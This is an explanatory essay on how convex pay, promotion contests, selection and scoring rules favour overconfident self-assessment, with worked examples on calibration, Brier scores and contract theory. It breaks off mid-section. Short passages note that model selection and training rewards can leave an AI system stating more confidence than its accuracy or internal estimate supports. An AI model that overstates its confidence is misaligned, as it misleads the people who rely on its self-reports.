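# How Pay, Scoring and Selection Favour Overconfident Self-Assessment in AI Systems, Developers and Evaluators

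## What self-assessment, calibration and convex pay mean

Self-assessment is a person's or an AI system's judgment of how likely its own answer is to be right, or its own work to succeed. Psychologists call it overconfident when it is higher than the record supports, and economists have studied whether some forms of pay favour it. *Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees* (Larkin and Leider, 2011) describes a software vendor that paid its salespeople between 2% and 25% of a sale, at a rate that rose with the total a person had sold that quarter. Most of the money in such a job comes from very good quarters. Two equally skilled people may therefore expect different earnings from it, high if they expect very good quarters and poor if they expect ordinary ones. If a rival firm offers a flat rate on every sale, the more optimistic person is more likely to end up on the rising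 rate, whether or not the very good quarters ever come.

Larkin and Leider also cite a survey at an enterprise-software company, where the average salesperson expected to earn nearly eight times the average commission actually earned there over a year. The figure is hard to interpret. Nobody paid the respondents for accuracy, as Larkin and Leider point out, so some may have boasted. Optimists may have applied in greater numbers, or realists may have left. The job may also have taught people to expect too much. These explanations call for different remedies. For example, giving applicants better information would not stop boasting, and rewarding accurate forecasts would not bring back realists who had quit.

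The same difficulty arises in AI. Suppose a company builds many versions of a model and releases the one that scores highest on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". The released version may answer with more confidence than its accuracy justifies. The people who build and evaluate these models may also have their own reasons to sound sure.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three errors that researchers had studied under one name. Overestimation is too high a view of one's own performance, ability or chance of success, as when a student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but got three. Overplacement is too high a view of one's standing among others, as when a student thinks her score is the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs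 are accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a range that the respondent is 90% sure contains the true figure, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa, 2020) cites a study in which finance chiefs of large American companies gave 80% ranges for the year's stock market return, and the ranges contained the actual return 33% of the time.

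The three errors do not vary together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy can explain this without assuming vanity. Their model treats a quiz score as the sum of a common part (how easy the quiz was for everyone) and a personal part (skill or luck). After the quiz, a person has an imprecise sense of her own score and knows even less about how others did. If she is rational, she therefore adjusts her estimate of her own score partway towards what she expected beforehand, and adjusts her estimate of others' scores further in that direction.

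Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, and the common part, the personal part and the error vary equally. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives her gut feeling a weight of two-thirds in judging herself and one-third in judging others. Suppose also that her gut feeling happens to be accurate. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 2, she puts herself at 3 and the others at 4. She overestimates her own score by a point, yet places herself a point below the others, though everyone scored the same. On an easy quiz where everyone scores 8, she puts herself at 7 and the others at 6, so she underestimates her own score by a point and places herself a point above the others.

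Different rewards therefore attract different people. A bonus for passing a fixed target appeals to those who overestimate themselves, and hard targets should attract more of them. People who overplace themselves are drawn to prizes for beating their colleagues, though a hard contest may well deter them. Overprecision can make a demanding bonus less appealing. A salesperson who expects to miss the target, and is too sure of that estimate, underestimates her chance of reaching it in a lucky quarter.

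Pay can sort the overconfident from the rest only if there are also lasting differences in how overconfident people are, and psychologists disagree on whether there are. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, looked for consistency across topics, dates and methods of measurement, and found only mixed evidence of a trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, concede that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but using the statistical methods of personality research, they find a stable "core overconfidence" that all three kinds share. On either view, one quiz is a poor way to pick out an overconfident person. Sorting may not need a lifelong trait, though, since a mistaken view of one's own sales would only have to outlast the job search.

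### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

Engineers treat an AI system's self-assessment as an output separate from its answer, and they want it because somebody has to act on the answer. *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a box that holds either $100 or nothing. A player has $20 and may keep it or hand it back to open the box. An AI system predicts that the money is there and gives its confidence in that prediction. Opening the box is worth $100 times that confidence, so the player should open it whenever the confidence exceeds 20%. The paper puts the threshold at 25% because it mistakenly subtracts the $20 from the winnings but not from the loss. Its main point still holds, which is that an error in the confidence affects this player's decision only if it crosses the threshold.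 She would open the box whether the system reported 70% or 90%.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is the ability to assign higher probabilities to its successes than to its failures, whatever the average probability. An agent can have either without the other, so researchers use several measures.

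The simplest measure of overconfidence is the mean stated probability minus the success rate. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa cite physicians who diagnosed pneumonia with 88% confidence and were right 20% of the time, a gap of 68 points. Because this measure averages over all claims, errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent that states 90% confidence on five tasks and 30% on five others, and succeeds on three in each group, shows no gap. Expected calibration error avoids this problem by grouping claims by stated probability, taking the absolute gap within each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. In this example, it is 0.30.

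The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better, and calibration and discrimination both improve it. It is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn success was given a higher probability than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking.

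An agent that attempts ten tasks, gives itself a 90% chance of success on each and succeeds on six is overconfident by 30 points. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The table compares this with three other ways of assessing the same ten results.

| Stated probabilities | Mean stated minus success rate | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 30 points | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
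| 60% on every task | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five tasks (four succeed), 40% on five (two succeed) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 99% on the six successes, 90% on the four failures | 35 points | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The agent that always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which task to check. The agent that says 99% and 90% is the most overconfident of the four, yet anyone who knew its record could treat 90% as a warning of failure and be right every time. An agent that truly succeeded nine times in ten would manage six or fewer successes in about one of every eighty sets of ten tasks, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap, but ten tasks are too few to establish a 10-point gap.

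All these measures take a probability for each item, and Moore and Healy object that such data cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur has overrated both her performance on the question and the precision of her knowledge. About 74% of the overestimation studies they reviewed had this design. Usage therefore varies, and Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa list the gap between mean confidence and the share of correct answers under overprecision. One way to separate the two is to ask for a probability for every possible total score. The centre of that distribution then shows overestimation, and its width shows overprecision. Moore (2026), in *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, plans a similar comparison of people with large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, and will count a reported distribution as overprecise if it is narrower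 than the true one.

### Linear and convex pay

Pay is linear when each extra unit of result adds the same amount, and convex when it rises faster at high results than at low ones. The standard example of convex pay is a stock option, the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. If the fixed price is $100, the option pays nothing when the share ends at $80 and $20 when it ends at $120. Those payoffs average $10, but the option would pay nothing if the share ended at the average price of $100. Under convex pay, a wider spread of results can therefore raise average pay even when the average result stays the same. Economists also use the word for bonuses that jump at a threshold and prizes that go only to the winner, although these do not fit the strict mathematical definition.

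Larkin and Leider used both kinds of pay in an experiment with multiplication problems. The linear scheme paid $0.30 a point. The convex scheme paid between $0.20 and $0.50 a point. Its rate applied to the whole score and rose in steps set around each person's best score in two practice rounds. For someone whose best practice score was 20, the schemes paid as follows.

| Score | Linear pay | Convex pay |
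|---|---|---|
| 16 | $4.80 | $3.20 |
| 20 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 23 | $6.90 | $8.05 |
| 26 | $7.80 | $13.00 |

Suppose this person will score either 20 or 23. Compared with the linear scheme, the convex scheme pays her $1.00 less if she scores 20 and $1.15 more if she scores 23, so it is the better choice if her chance of scoring 23 is above about 47%. Suppose the true chance is 20% but she believes it is 60%. She chooses the convex scheme because she expects to earn $6.83 from it and $6.54 from the linear one. On average, she will earn $5.61, but the linear scheme would have paid her $6.18. If both schemes had been linear and one had paid more per point, she would have chosen the better one despite her mistaken belief.

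Choosing the convex scheme doesn't prove overconfidence. A person who really will score 23 should take it, and someone who enjoys a gamble might too, so Larkin and Leider also measured their subjects' taste for risk. Convex pay also has effects that don't depend on overconfidence. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor understood its accelerating commission well enough to exploit it. They timed their deals around it and agreed to much lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them best. The mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of revenue.

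### Five routes from reward to overconfidence

A reward can leave an organisation with overconfident self-assessments in at least five ways. The table applies each to the sales job.

| Route | What happens | Data that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | People who overrate their future sales choose the climbing commission | Forecasts from before the choice, and a comparison group that draws its scheme by lot |
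| Retention | Realists quit, while optimists stay and wait for the big quarter | Forecasts at hiring from everyone, including those who later leave |
| Selection by outcome | Managers keep the top sellers, or those who sound surest | Forecasts and results of the people whom managers turned away |
| Change in beliefs | The scheme raises what people privately expect | Forecasts from the same people before and after they draw a scheme by lot, with a reward for accuracy |
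| Strategic overstatement | People forecast more than they expect, because a bold forecast impresses | The forecast they give their manager beside a private one that pays for accuracy, or beside a bet |

Assigning pay schemes at random is the best way to separate sorting from a change in beliefs, since people who did not choose their scheme cannot have sorted into it. In Larkin and Leider's experiment, about 38% of predictions were too high both in the randomly assigned control group and in the groups that could choose. That counts against the idea that having a choice inflates confidence. It is weaker evidence on convex pay itself, because members of the control group were randomly assigned a scheme again each round and so experienced both kinds. In the groups that could choose, people also picked their scheme before predicting their score each round, so a high prediction might have resulted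 from the pick instead of causing it. Predictions from the practice rounds avoid this problem because nobody had yet been given a choice.

Surveying only current staff can mislead, because those who stay may differ from those who leave. If five of ten recruits overestimate their earnings by 20% and the other five are accurate, the average overestimate is 10%. If four of the accurate recruits and one optimist then leave, the average rises to 16%, though nobody has changed their mind. Surveys taken before and after the departures would seem to show a change in beliefs. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa report an example from trucking, where drivers who overestimated their weekly miles were less likely to resign.

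When candidates are selected by outcome, the missing data concern those that lost. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that each succeed on 60% of tasks, and their average self-assessments are spread evenly from 50% to 70%. The group's self-assessments are accurate on average. If reviewers prefer the most confident version and the developer keeps it, the product is overconfident by 10 points, and an evaluator could find out why only by examining the nine discarded versions. Rewards applied during training make the cause harder to identify because they change the model itself. The model's internal estimate of its success may have risen, or the model may have learned to report more confidence than an unchanged estimate would warrant. Comparing its stated confidence with its behaviour, such as when it declines a task or asks for help, gives some evidence of which happened.

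Overstatement is the hardest of the five to establish, since it requires evidence of what the agent really believes. Economists look for this evidence by paying for accurate reports or by observing choices. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa describe an experiment by Murad and colleagues (2016) in which unpaid reports were overconfident on hard questions, while reports paid for accuracy were underconfident on both hard and easy questions. Lower confidence under payment doesn't necessarily mean that the unpaid reports were overstated, because money may also make people think harder. Choices are also imperfect evidence of belief, because they reflect appetite for risk and guesses about what other people will do. A cleaner test would keep the pay the same and change the audience. If someone gives a higher forecast to the manager who decides on her promotion than to a stranger who will never meet that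 manager, she is probably overstating her forecast to the manager.

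## Contract theory: why convex pay draws and keeps overconfident people

The basic sorting result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a worker faces two independent tasks and succeeds at each with probability *p*. Scheme A pays 10 for each success, so it pays 20*p* on average. Scheme B pays 25 if both tasks succeed and nothing otherwise, so it pays 25*p*² on average. Workers therefore earn more on average under B if their *p* is above 0.8.

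A worker whose true *p* is 0.7 should take A, which pays her 14 on average. If she believes her *p* is 0.9, she expects 18 from A and 20.25 from B, so she takes B and earns only 12.25 on average. Her mistake raises her expected pay by 4 under A but by 8 under B, which is why she switches. A worker whose *p* really is 0.9 also takes B, and earns 20.25 on average. B therefore attracts both very able and overconfident workers, and the employer cannot tell them apart by their choice.

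Compared with scheme A, the employer saves 1.75 on each overconfident worker but pays each able one 2.25 more. B therefore lowers the wage bill only if more than 56% of those who take it are overconfident. A smaller prize saves the employer more. People who believe their *p* is 0.9 will choose B as long as the prize is above 22.22. With a prize just above that, the able earn about 18, as they would under A, but the overconfident earn about 10.89. The employer saves 3.11 on each overconfident worker and loses almost nothing on the able. The exploitation hypothesis uses this reasoning to claim that firms give overconfident people option-heavy pay because such people overvalue it and so cost less to employ.

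Sorting can occur without convex pay, as long as pay depends more on success under one scheme than under the other. If the alternative to scheme A were a fixed wage of 15, the same overconfident worker would choose A, expecting 18, and earn 14 on average. Convex pay strengthens the effect because the same error about *p* changes the expected prize by more.

### An employer who knows about the mistake

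In the example, the employer only posts two schemes and waits. Sautmann (2011) asked in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs* what an employer would offer a particular worker if she knew he misjudged his ability. His output depends on his ability, his effort and luck. The employer sees the output but not the effort, and pays him *rY* + *K*, where *Y* is the value of his output, *r* is a piece rate and *K* is a fixed sum, which may be negative. The worker chooses the effort that seems best to him given *r*. For each *r*, the employer lowers *K* until the worker thinks the job is only just as good as his best alternative. She then picks the *r* that gives her the most profit.

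If the worker judges himself accurately and neither side minds risk, the best *r* is 1. In effect, the employer sells him the business for a fixed fee, and he keeps the value of everything he produces. If he is overconfident, she sets *r* above 1. He overvalues a higher rate, so he accepts a larger increase in the fee than the increase in the rate is worth.

Suppose a worker's ability contributes $2,000 to his output. He can add $1,000 through effort that he would want $500 to compensate for, or $1,500 through effort that he would want $1,125 to compensate for, with the compensation rising smoothly in between. His best alternative is worth $1,000. If he judges his ability accurately, he adds $1,000, keeps the whole $3,000 and pays his employer a $1,500 fee, which leaves him with $1,000 after subtracting $500 for his effort. If he instead believes his ability contributes $2,500, he will agree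 to a $2,000 fee for keeping all his output and end up with $500, half of what he could have had elsewhere. The employer's most profitable offer is even worse for him. She pays him $1.50 for each dollar of output and charges a $3,875 fee. He adds $1,500 and expects to end up with $1,000, but he gets $250 and she makes $2,125.

The steeper rate also wastes effort, since the last $500 of output costs the worker $625. When ability and effort reinforce each other, as they do in most skilled work, an overconfident worker works too hard at any given rate. Sautmann shows that someone who cared about total welfare would therefore lower the worker's rate, but a profit-maximising employer raises it. In some versions of the model, the employer would always gain by raising the rate further. Real workers can't pay unlimited fees, and most dislike risk. In models that include this dislike of risk, steeper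 pay is not always best for the employer.

### When overconfidence leads to flatter pay

Gervais, Heaton and Odean (2011) studied a manager who decides whether his firm should take on a risky project. As Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa describe the model, he receives information about the project's chances that the shareholders cannot see. He dislikes risk and they don't mind it, so he may turn down a project they would want unless his pay rewards success enough. His overconfidence is overprecision, meaning that he thinks his information is more reliable than it is. Good news therefore makes him too sure that the project will succeed, and bad news too sure that it will fail.

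A small example shows how this can help the shareholders. Suppose the manager values pay at its square root, so each extra dollar matters less to him. He gets $100 if he chooses a safe project and $81 if he chooses a risky one and it fails. After good news, the risky project has a 40% chance of success. A manager who knows this will take the risky project only if success pays him at least about $132. If he trusts his information too much and puts the chance at 50%, $121 is enough. The shareholders can therefore offer him flatter pay and still get the decision they want. If other firms would compete for him, the shareholders may have to return the saving to him as salary. He then earns as much on average as an accurate manager would, with less risk, so his overconfidence leaves him better off.

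Gervais, Heaton and Odean also let the manager decide whether to gather the information, which takes effort. Overconfidence helps the firm here too. An overconfident manager overrates how much his research will improve the decision, and his pay depends on the result, so the firm can get him to do the research for less money.

The conclusion reverses when overconfidence is extreme. Suppose that after the same good news he thinks success is 90% likely. Very little extra pay will now make him choose the project. But a dollar paid only on success costs the firm 40 cents on average and seems worth nearly 90 cents to him, so the firm can replace a good part of his salary with options and he will think he has gained. His pay becomes highly convex because he and the firm disagree about the odds, even though he no longer needs the incentive. He also carries far more risk than he realises.

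De la Rosa (2007), in *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard*, found the same reversal in a model of effort and named the two forces. The incentive effect flattens pay because someone who overrates how much his effort matters will work hard for a smaller bonus. The wager effect steepens pay because someone who overrates his chance of success will bet on it, and the employer is glad to take the other side.

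To see how the effects compete, suppose a project brings in 460 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails. It succeeds 60% of the time if the worker tries hard and 40% if she doesn't. She also values pay at its square root, minus 2 if she tries hard. Effort raises her chance of success by 20 percentage points, so for her to try hard, success pay must be worth at least 10 more to her than failure pay. The table gives the resulting contracts for three workers who differ only in their beliefs. Competing employers bid average pay up to the project's average revenue of 280. A single employer pays just enough to make the job seem worth 14 to the worker, which is what a worker with accurate beliefs gets under competition.

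| Believed chance of success with and without effort | Competing employers: pay on success / failure | True average value to worker | Single employer: pay on success / failure | Average pay | True average value to worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (accurate) | 400 / 100 | 14.0 | 400 / 100 | 280 | 14.0 |
| 65% and 40% | 379 / 132 | 14.3 | 353 / 117 | 259 | 13.6 |
| 90% and 50% | 458 / 13 | 12.3 | 305 / 8 | 186 | 9.6 |

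The slightly overconfident worker, who believes 65%, overrates the value of her effort, so a smaller gap in pay is enough to motivate her. She gains from carrying less risk if employers compete for her, but she loses if there is only one employer, because it keeps the saving and also pays her less for a job that looks better to her than it is.

The worker who believes she has a 90% chance of success loses in both markets. She puts the odds of success at 9 to 1, six times the true odds of 1.5 to 1. Employers keep moving pay from failure to success until an extra dollar would be worth six times as much to her after a failure as after a success. The resulting pay gap is much larger than the one needed to motivate her. Competition keeps her average pay at 280 but doesn't stop employers from offering her this risky contract.

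Overconfidence can also make people work less. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa point out that this may happen under a fixed quota, because a salesperson who is sure of reaching it sees little need to make extra calls. De la Rosa describes an agent with a "Midas touch", who believes a project will succeed because he is involved. He overrates the project's chances but underrates how much his effort matters, so he needs a larger bonus to work hard. If this effect is large enough, the employer pays more than she would pay a worker with accurate beliefs, and both are worse off. A threshold bonus may therefore attract overconfident people and then lead them to work less.

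### Promotion contests

Overconfident people may win promotion contests even if nobody designed the pay with them in mind and they could not choose between pay schemes. Goel and Thakor (2008) modelled managers who each choose a project, and the one whose project does best becomes chief executive. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa explain that the overconfident managers in this model underestimate the risk of their projects, so they unintentionally choose riskier ones. When they are lucky, they produce better results than lucky managers who judged the risk correctly. The firm sees only the results, so it mistakes some of the luck for ability.

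If ten equally able managers compete for a promotion that goes to whoever earns the most, an overconfident manager can gain an advantage by taking more risk. Say nine of them choose projects that will certainly earn 100, and the tenth chooses one that is equally likely to earn 120 or 80, because she wrongly thinks 120 is nearly certain. She wins the promotion half the time, whereas a random draw would give her a one-in-ten chance. She would have no advantage over a single rival with a safe project, because each would win half the time.

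This is selection by outcome, unlike the sorting in schemes A and B. Better information for applicants would not prevent it, since the managers never chose the contest over another form of pay. A firm could reduce it by judging managers on the risks they took as well as their results. But it may not want to, because in Goel and Thakor's model, shareholders do better with a moderately overconfident chief executive than with a fully rational one. A promotion rule that favours overconfident managers might therefore suit shareholders, provided they can screen out or later dismiss the extreme cases.

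Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa summarise theoretical work by Santos-Pinto (2008, 2010) in which workers who underrate their colleagues overestimate their own chance of winning the top prize. When confidence and effort reinforce each other, a firm can therefore get the same effort with smaller prizes. The firm may also prefer a contest to individual bonuses, because a contest lets it profit from each worker's low opinion of the others.

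### Why the overconfident stay

Convex pay often comes with a delay. A company grants options or a bonus that the employee loses if she leaves before a set date, called the vesting date. Until then, her reason to stay depends on what she thinks the award will be worth.

Suppose an employee will receive a bonus of 100 next year if her division reaches its target and she is still there. The true chance of reaching the target is 30%. A rival firm offers her 45 more in salary for the year and no bonus. If she judges the chance correctly, staying is worth 30 to her and she leaves. If she thinks the chance is 60%, staying seems worth 60 and she turns the offer down. The bonus costs her employer 30 on average for each person who stays, whatever that person believes. Any outside offer worth between 30 and 60 therefore draws away the realists and leaves the optimists. The employer gains because retention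 is cheaper and because it can recover training costs only from people who stay.

The argument works only if the employee overrates her prospects in this specific job. If she thinks she would beat any target at any firm, a rival with a similar bonus will look just as good to her, or better if the bonus is larger. People who overrate their talent in general might even leave more often, for instance to found a company. The truck drivers who were less likely to resign had overestimated their miles in their current job, which is the kind of mistake the theory requires.

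Optimism about an ordinary commission could also keep someone in a job, so convex pay isn't essential for retention. Options and threshold bonuses make the effect larger when they turn small errors about performance into large errors about pay. They also stop retaining people more abruptly. If the share price falls so far that even an optimist expects her options to pay nothing, she has no more reason to wait for them than anyone else.

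### Why an overconfident executive might hold more options

If overconfident executives receive more options, exploitation is one possible reason. *Executive Overconfidence and Compensation Structure*, by Lisic, Humphery-Jenner, Nanda and Silveri, tests that explanation against two alternatives. One of them, the weak-incentive hypothesis, applies the incentive effect to executives. It predicts that overconfident executives receive fewer options, because they need less encouragement and strong incentives might push them into reckless investments.

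Like the exploitation hypothesis, the strong-incentive hypothesis predicts that firms give overconfident executives more options than realistic ones, but here the firm uses the options to motivate effort. Some effort is so hard to motivate that a realistic executive would require more options than it is worth to the firm, so the firm doesn't offer them. An overconfident executive would make the same effort for fewer options, which makes them worth offering, so he ends up with more than the realist.

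Since both hypotheses predict more options for the overconfident, Lisic and her co-authors looked for situations in which they diverge:

- **A stronger bargaining position.** Under exploitation, options are worth more to the executive than they cost the firm, so extra pay comes as options. Under the strong-incentive hypothesis he has enough of them already and, because he dislikes risk, values more of them below their cost. His extra pay comes as cash.
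- **Closer monitoring by the board.** Monitoring can replace options that were there to motivate. It can't replace options that were there because the executive overvalues them, so under exploitation a firm has less reason to cut them.
- **A rule that makes options more expensive for the firm.** If the executive overvalues options, the firm must give him more cash and stock to make up for a cut than it would give a realist.

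Their data on executives were more consistent with exploitation on all three points. But the first test depends on an assumption about why powerful executives ask for options. An executive might ask because he overvalues them, or because he knows something good about the company that outsiders do not, in which case nobody is exploiting him.

Firms may also pay overconfident people more because they are useful to their colleagues. In a model by Gervais and Goldstein (2007), which Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa review, two people work on a joint project and each is tempted to leave the effort to the other. One overrates his skill and works harder. His partner knows this and works harder too, because their efforts reinforce each other. Up to a point, the firm and both workers gain, and the overconfident one gets the larger share of the pay when the project succeeds.

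### Competition, learning and a taste for risk

Competition among employers weakens the claim that firms profit from overconfidence, but it does not necessarily return the gain to the overconfident workers. If each success under schemes A and B is worth 10 to an employer, scheme A just breaks even. Half the workers who choose B have a true *p* of 0.9 and half have a true *p* of 0.7, but all of them believe theirs is 0.9. Employers competing for these workers will raise the prize until they break even, at about 24.60. The workers with a true *p* of 0.9 then earn 19.90 on average, compared with 18 under A, while the overconfident workers earn 12.10, compared with 14. The overconfident workers therefore subsidise the others, and the firms make no profit. No rival can separate the two groups by offering a different menu of schemes, because people with the same beliefs and tastes make the same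 choices. A test might separate them if it predicted success well enough.

These models also assume that the employer and the applicant know they disagree and that neither changes their mind. De la Rosa defends this by supposing that the employer has learned that applicants' opinions of themselves carry no information, so she judges every applicant by the average. An applicant then learns nothing about himself in particular from her opinion and has no reason to adopt it. A more suspicious applicant might still wonder why the employer is so willing to bet against him.

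People should learn more from results than from offers, but under convex pay they can learn slowly. Suppose a worker is initially 90% sure that her *p* is 0.9, and thinks the only other possibility is 0.7. She takes scheme B and wins the prize in five rounds out of ten, which is about what a *p* of 0.7 would produce. If she follows Bayes's rule and looks only at the prizes, she is now 44% sure that her *p* is 0.9, and the two schemes look almost equal to her. Ten rounds take less than three months if they are weekly, but ten years if the prize is an annual bonus, and she may well have changed jobs before then.

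People may also avoid learning how able they are. Santos-Pinto and de la Rosa describe a model by Bénabou and Tirole (2002) in which someone who expects to procrastinate chooses not to find out his ability, because confidence will later help him start work. In an experiment by Eil and Rao (2011), participants who had received bad news about their rank were less likely to choose to learn their exact rank, and some paid to avoid learning it.

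Employers may have reasons not to correct workers' overconfidence. Fang and Moscarini (2005) modelled a firm that knows more about its workers' ability than they do. If it pays them according to its evaluations, overconfident workers learn, on average, that they are worse than they thought, and they may stop trying. The firm may therefore prefer to pay everyone the same. This complicates the exploitation story, since the best way to preserve overconfidence may be to avoid basing pay on individual evaluations. Nafziger (2011) found a related distortion in job assignments. A firm that knows its workers' skills better than they do places too many of them in the job that suits high skill, because the assignment boosts their confidence and the firm can then pay them less to work hard.

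Attitudes to risk also affect who takes scheme B. A gambler who knows her *p* is 0.7 might choose it, while an overconfident worker who believes her *p* is 0.9 but values pay at its square root will choose A. Employers save money on the gambler too, but she knows what she is giving up, so calling this exploitation would be odd.

A single choice between two schemes can't separate these motives, but a richer set of choices might. Sinander's *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* shows that an agent's preferences among contracts can in principle reveal the parameters of the standard effort model, and uses such preferences to define confidence and optimism separately. A simpler method is to tell people their true chances and let them choose again. The overconfident worker would move to scheme A if she believed what she was told, while the gambler would stay with B.

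## Scoring theory: when a reward makes an honest probability the best answer

An employer learns little about a worker's beliefs by watching him choose between two pay schemes. She could instead ask him to estimate his chance of success and pay him for the accuracy of his estimate, but some payment formulas pay him more if he overstates his confidence. In 1950, Brier proposed the best-known formula that avoids this.

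### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose an agent believes that its answer is right with probability *p*, and reports the probability *r*. Its reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so it gets 1 − (1 − *r*)² if the answer is right and 1 − *r*² if the answer is wrong. Weighting the two by its own belief, it expects

*p*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise. The agent therefore does best by reporting exactly what it believes.

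A simpler reward, which gives *r* for a right answer and 1 − *r* for a wrong one, favours extreme reports over honest ones, even though confidence raises the reward when the agent is right and lowers it when the agent is wrong. The expected reward is 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)*r*, which rises with *r* when *p* is above one half and falls when *p* is below it. The agent should therefore report 1 if it thinks it is more likely right than wrong, and 0 if it thinks the opposite. The table shows both rewards for an agent that believes its probability of being right is 0.6.

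| Report | Expected linear reward | Expected reward of 1 minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) found the same fault in a linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. A forecaster gains by putting too much probability on the values she already considers most likely.

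The table also shows how weak the Brier incentive is near the honest answer. An agent that believes 0.6 loses only 0.01 by reporting 0.7. If the full reward is $1 and a listener's good opinion is worth 2 cents to the agent for every ten percentage points of confidence it states, the agent does best by reporting ten points above its belief. Paying for accuracy removes the profit from overstatement only if the payment is large compared with what the agent gains by sounding sure.

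The proof assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward. *Dual Scoring*, a note on how people respond to these rules, points out that economists usually state properness for agents who don't mind risk. Someone who values money at its square root and believes a claim is 90% likely to be true would do best to report about 0.83, because the lower figure earns her more if she is wrong. Her caution could hide real overconfidence. Experimenters can avoid this by paying in lottery tickets, so that a reward of 0.91 means a 91% chance of a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the prize then wants the highest average score, whatever her attitude to risk.

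### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scoring rules, which all share a structure that also determines who will want to take part. *Dual Scoring* describes a scoring rule as a menu in which each possible report earns one payment if the event happens and another if it does not. Reporting 0.6 under the Brier reward earns 0.84 for a right answer and 0.64 for a wrong one.

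The expected value of each item on the menu is a straight line when plotted against the agent's belief, *p*. An agent that picks the best item for its belief gets the value of the highest line at that point. Together, these highest values form a curve, *G*(*p*), which is always convex because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines. A convex curve never bends downwards. For the Brier reward, *G*(*p*) is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals 1 when *p* is 0 or 1 and falls to 0.75 when *p* is 0.5.

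The reasoning also works in reverse. Take any convex curve *G* and draw its tangent at each belief *p*. The heights of that tangent at the two ends of the graph give the payments for reporting *p*:

- if the event happens, *G*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*G*′(*p*);
- if it does not, *G*(*p*) − *p* *G*′(*p*),

where *G*′ is the slope. A convex curve never drops below its tangents, so an agent that believes *p* can't do better than the tangent drawn at *p*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the general result for events with finitely many outcomes. Savage (1971) developed it, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version: apart from some technical conditions, a rule is proper if and only if it comes from a convex *G* in this way.

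If the curve has a straight stretch, the same rewards are best for several beliefs, so the agent has no reason to report one of those beliefs over another. Right-or-wrong grading has this defect because its curve is two straight lines that meet at one half. An agent graded that way gets the same reward for claiming 99% as for claiming 51%. A rule is strictly proper, meaning that honesty is the only best answer, when its curve has no straight stretches.

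Proper rules can disagree about which of two mistaken forecasters is better. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of an event with a true probability of 0.7. The Brier score slightly favours a forecast of 0.51 over one of 0.9, while the spherical score, also proper, favours 0.9. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, infinitely penalises a forecaster who was certain and wrong. An organisation that fears confident errors more than vague answers therefore has a reason to choose one rule over another, even though an honest forecast has the best expected score under all of them.

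The Brier score suits an organisation that doesn't know how people will use the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish (1989) that builds proper rules from simple decisions. For example, a buyer is offered a ticket that pays $1 if an answer is right, and she buys it whenever the reported probability is above the price. She may miss a good ticket if the report is too low, or buy a bad one if it is too high. When every price between $0 and $1 is equally likely, her average loss compared with perfect foresight is half the Brier score. The player who decides whether to give up $20 to open a box that may hold $100 faces just one of these prices. The logarithmic score gives more weight to prices near $0 and $1, where a decision depends on telling 99% from 99.9%.

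### Who accepts an offer to pay for accuracy

A proper rule makes honest reporting the best policy for those who take part, but they may first have to choose between the rule and an alternative. The convexity of *G* affects that choice. The argument below is derived from the theorem, not from experiments.

Suppose agents can accept the Brier reward on a task or take a fixed fee of 0.80. An agent that believes it has a 0.9 chance of success expects 0.91 from the reward, so it accepts. If its true chance is 0.6, it will get 0.67 on average. A calibrated agent with the same true chance correctly expects 0.76 on average, so it takes the fee. The table shows other beliefs about the same task.

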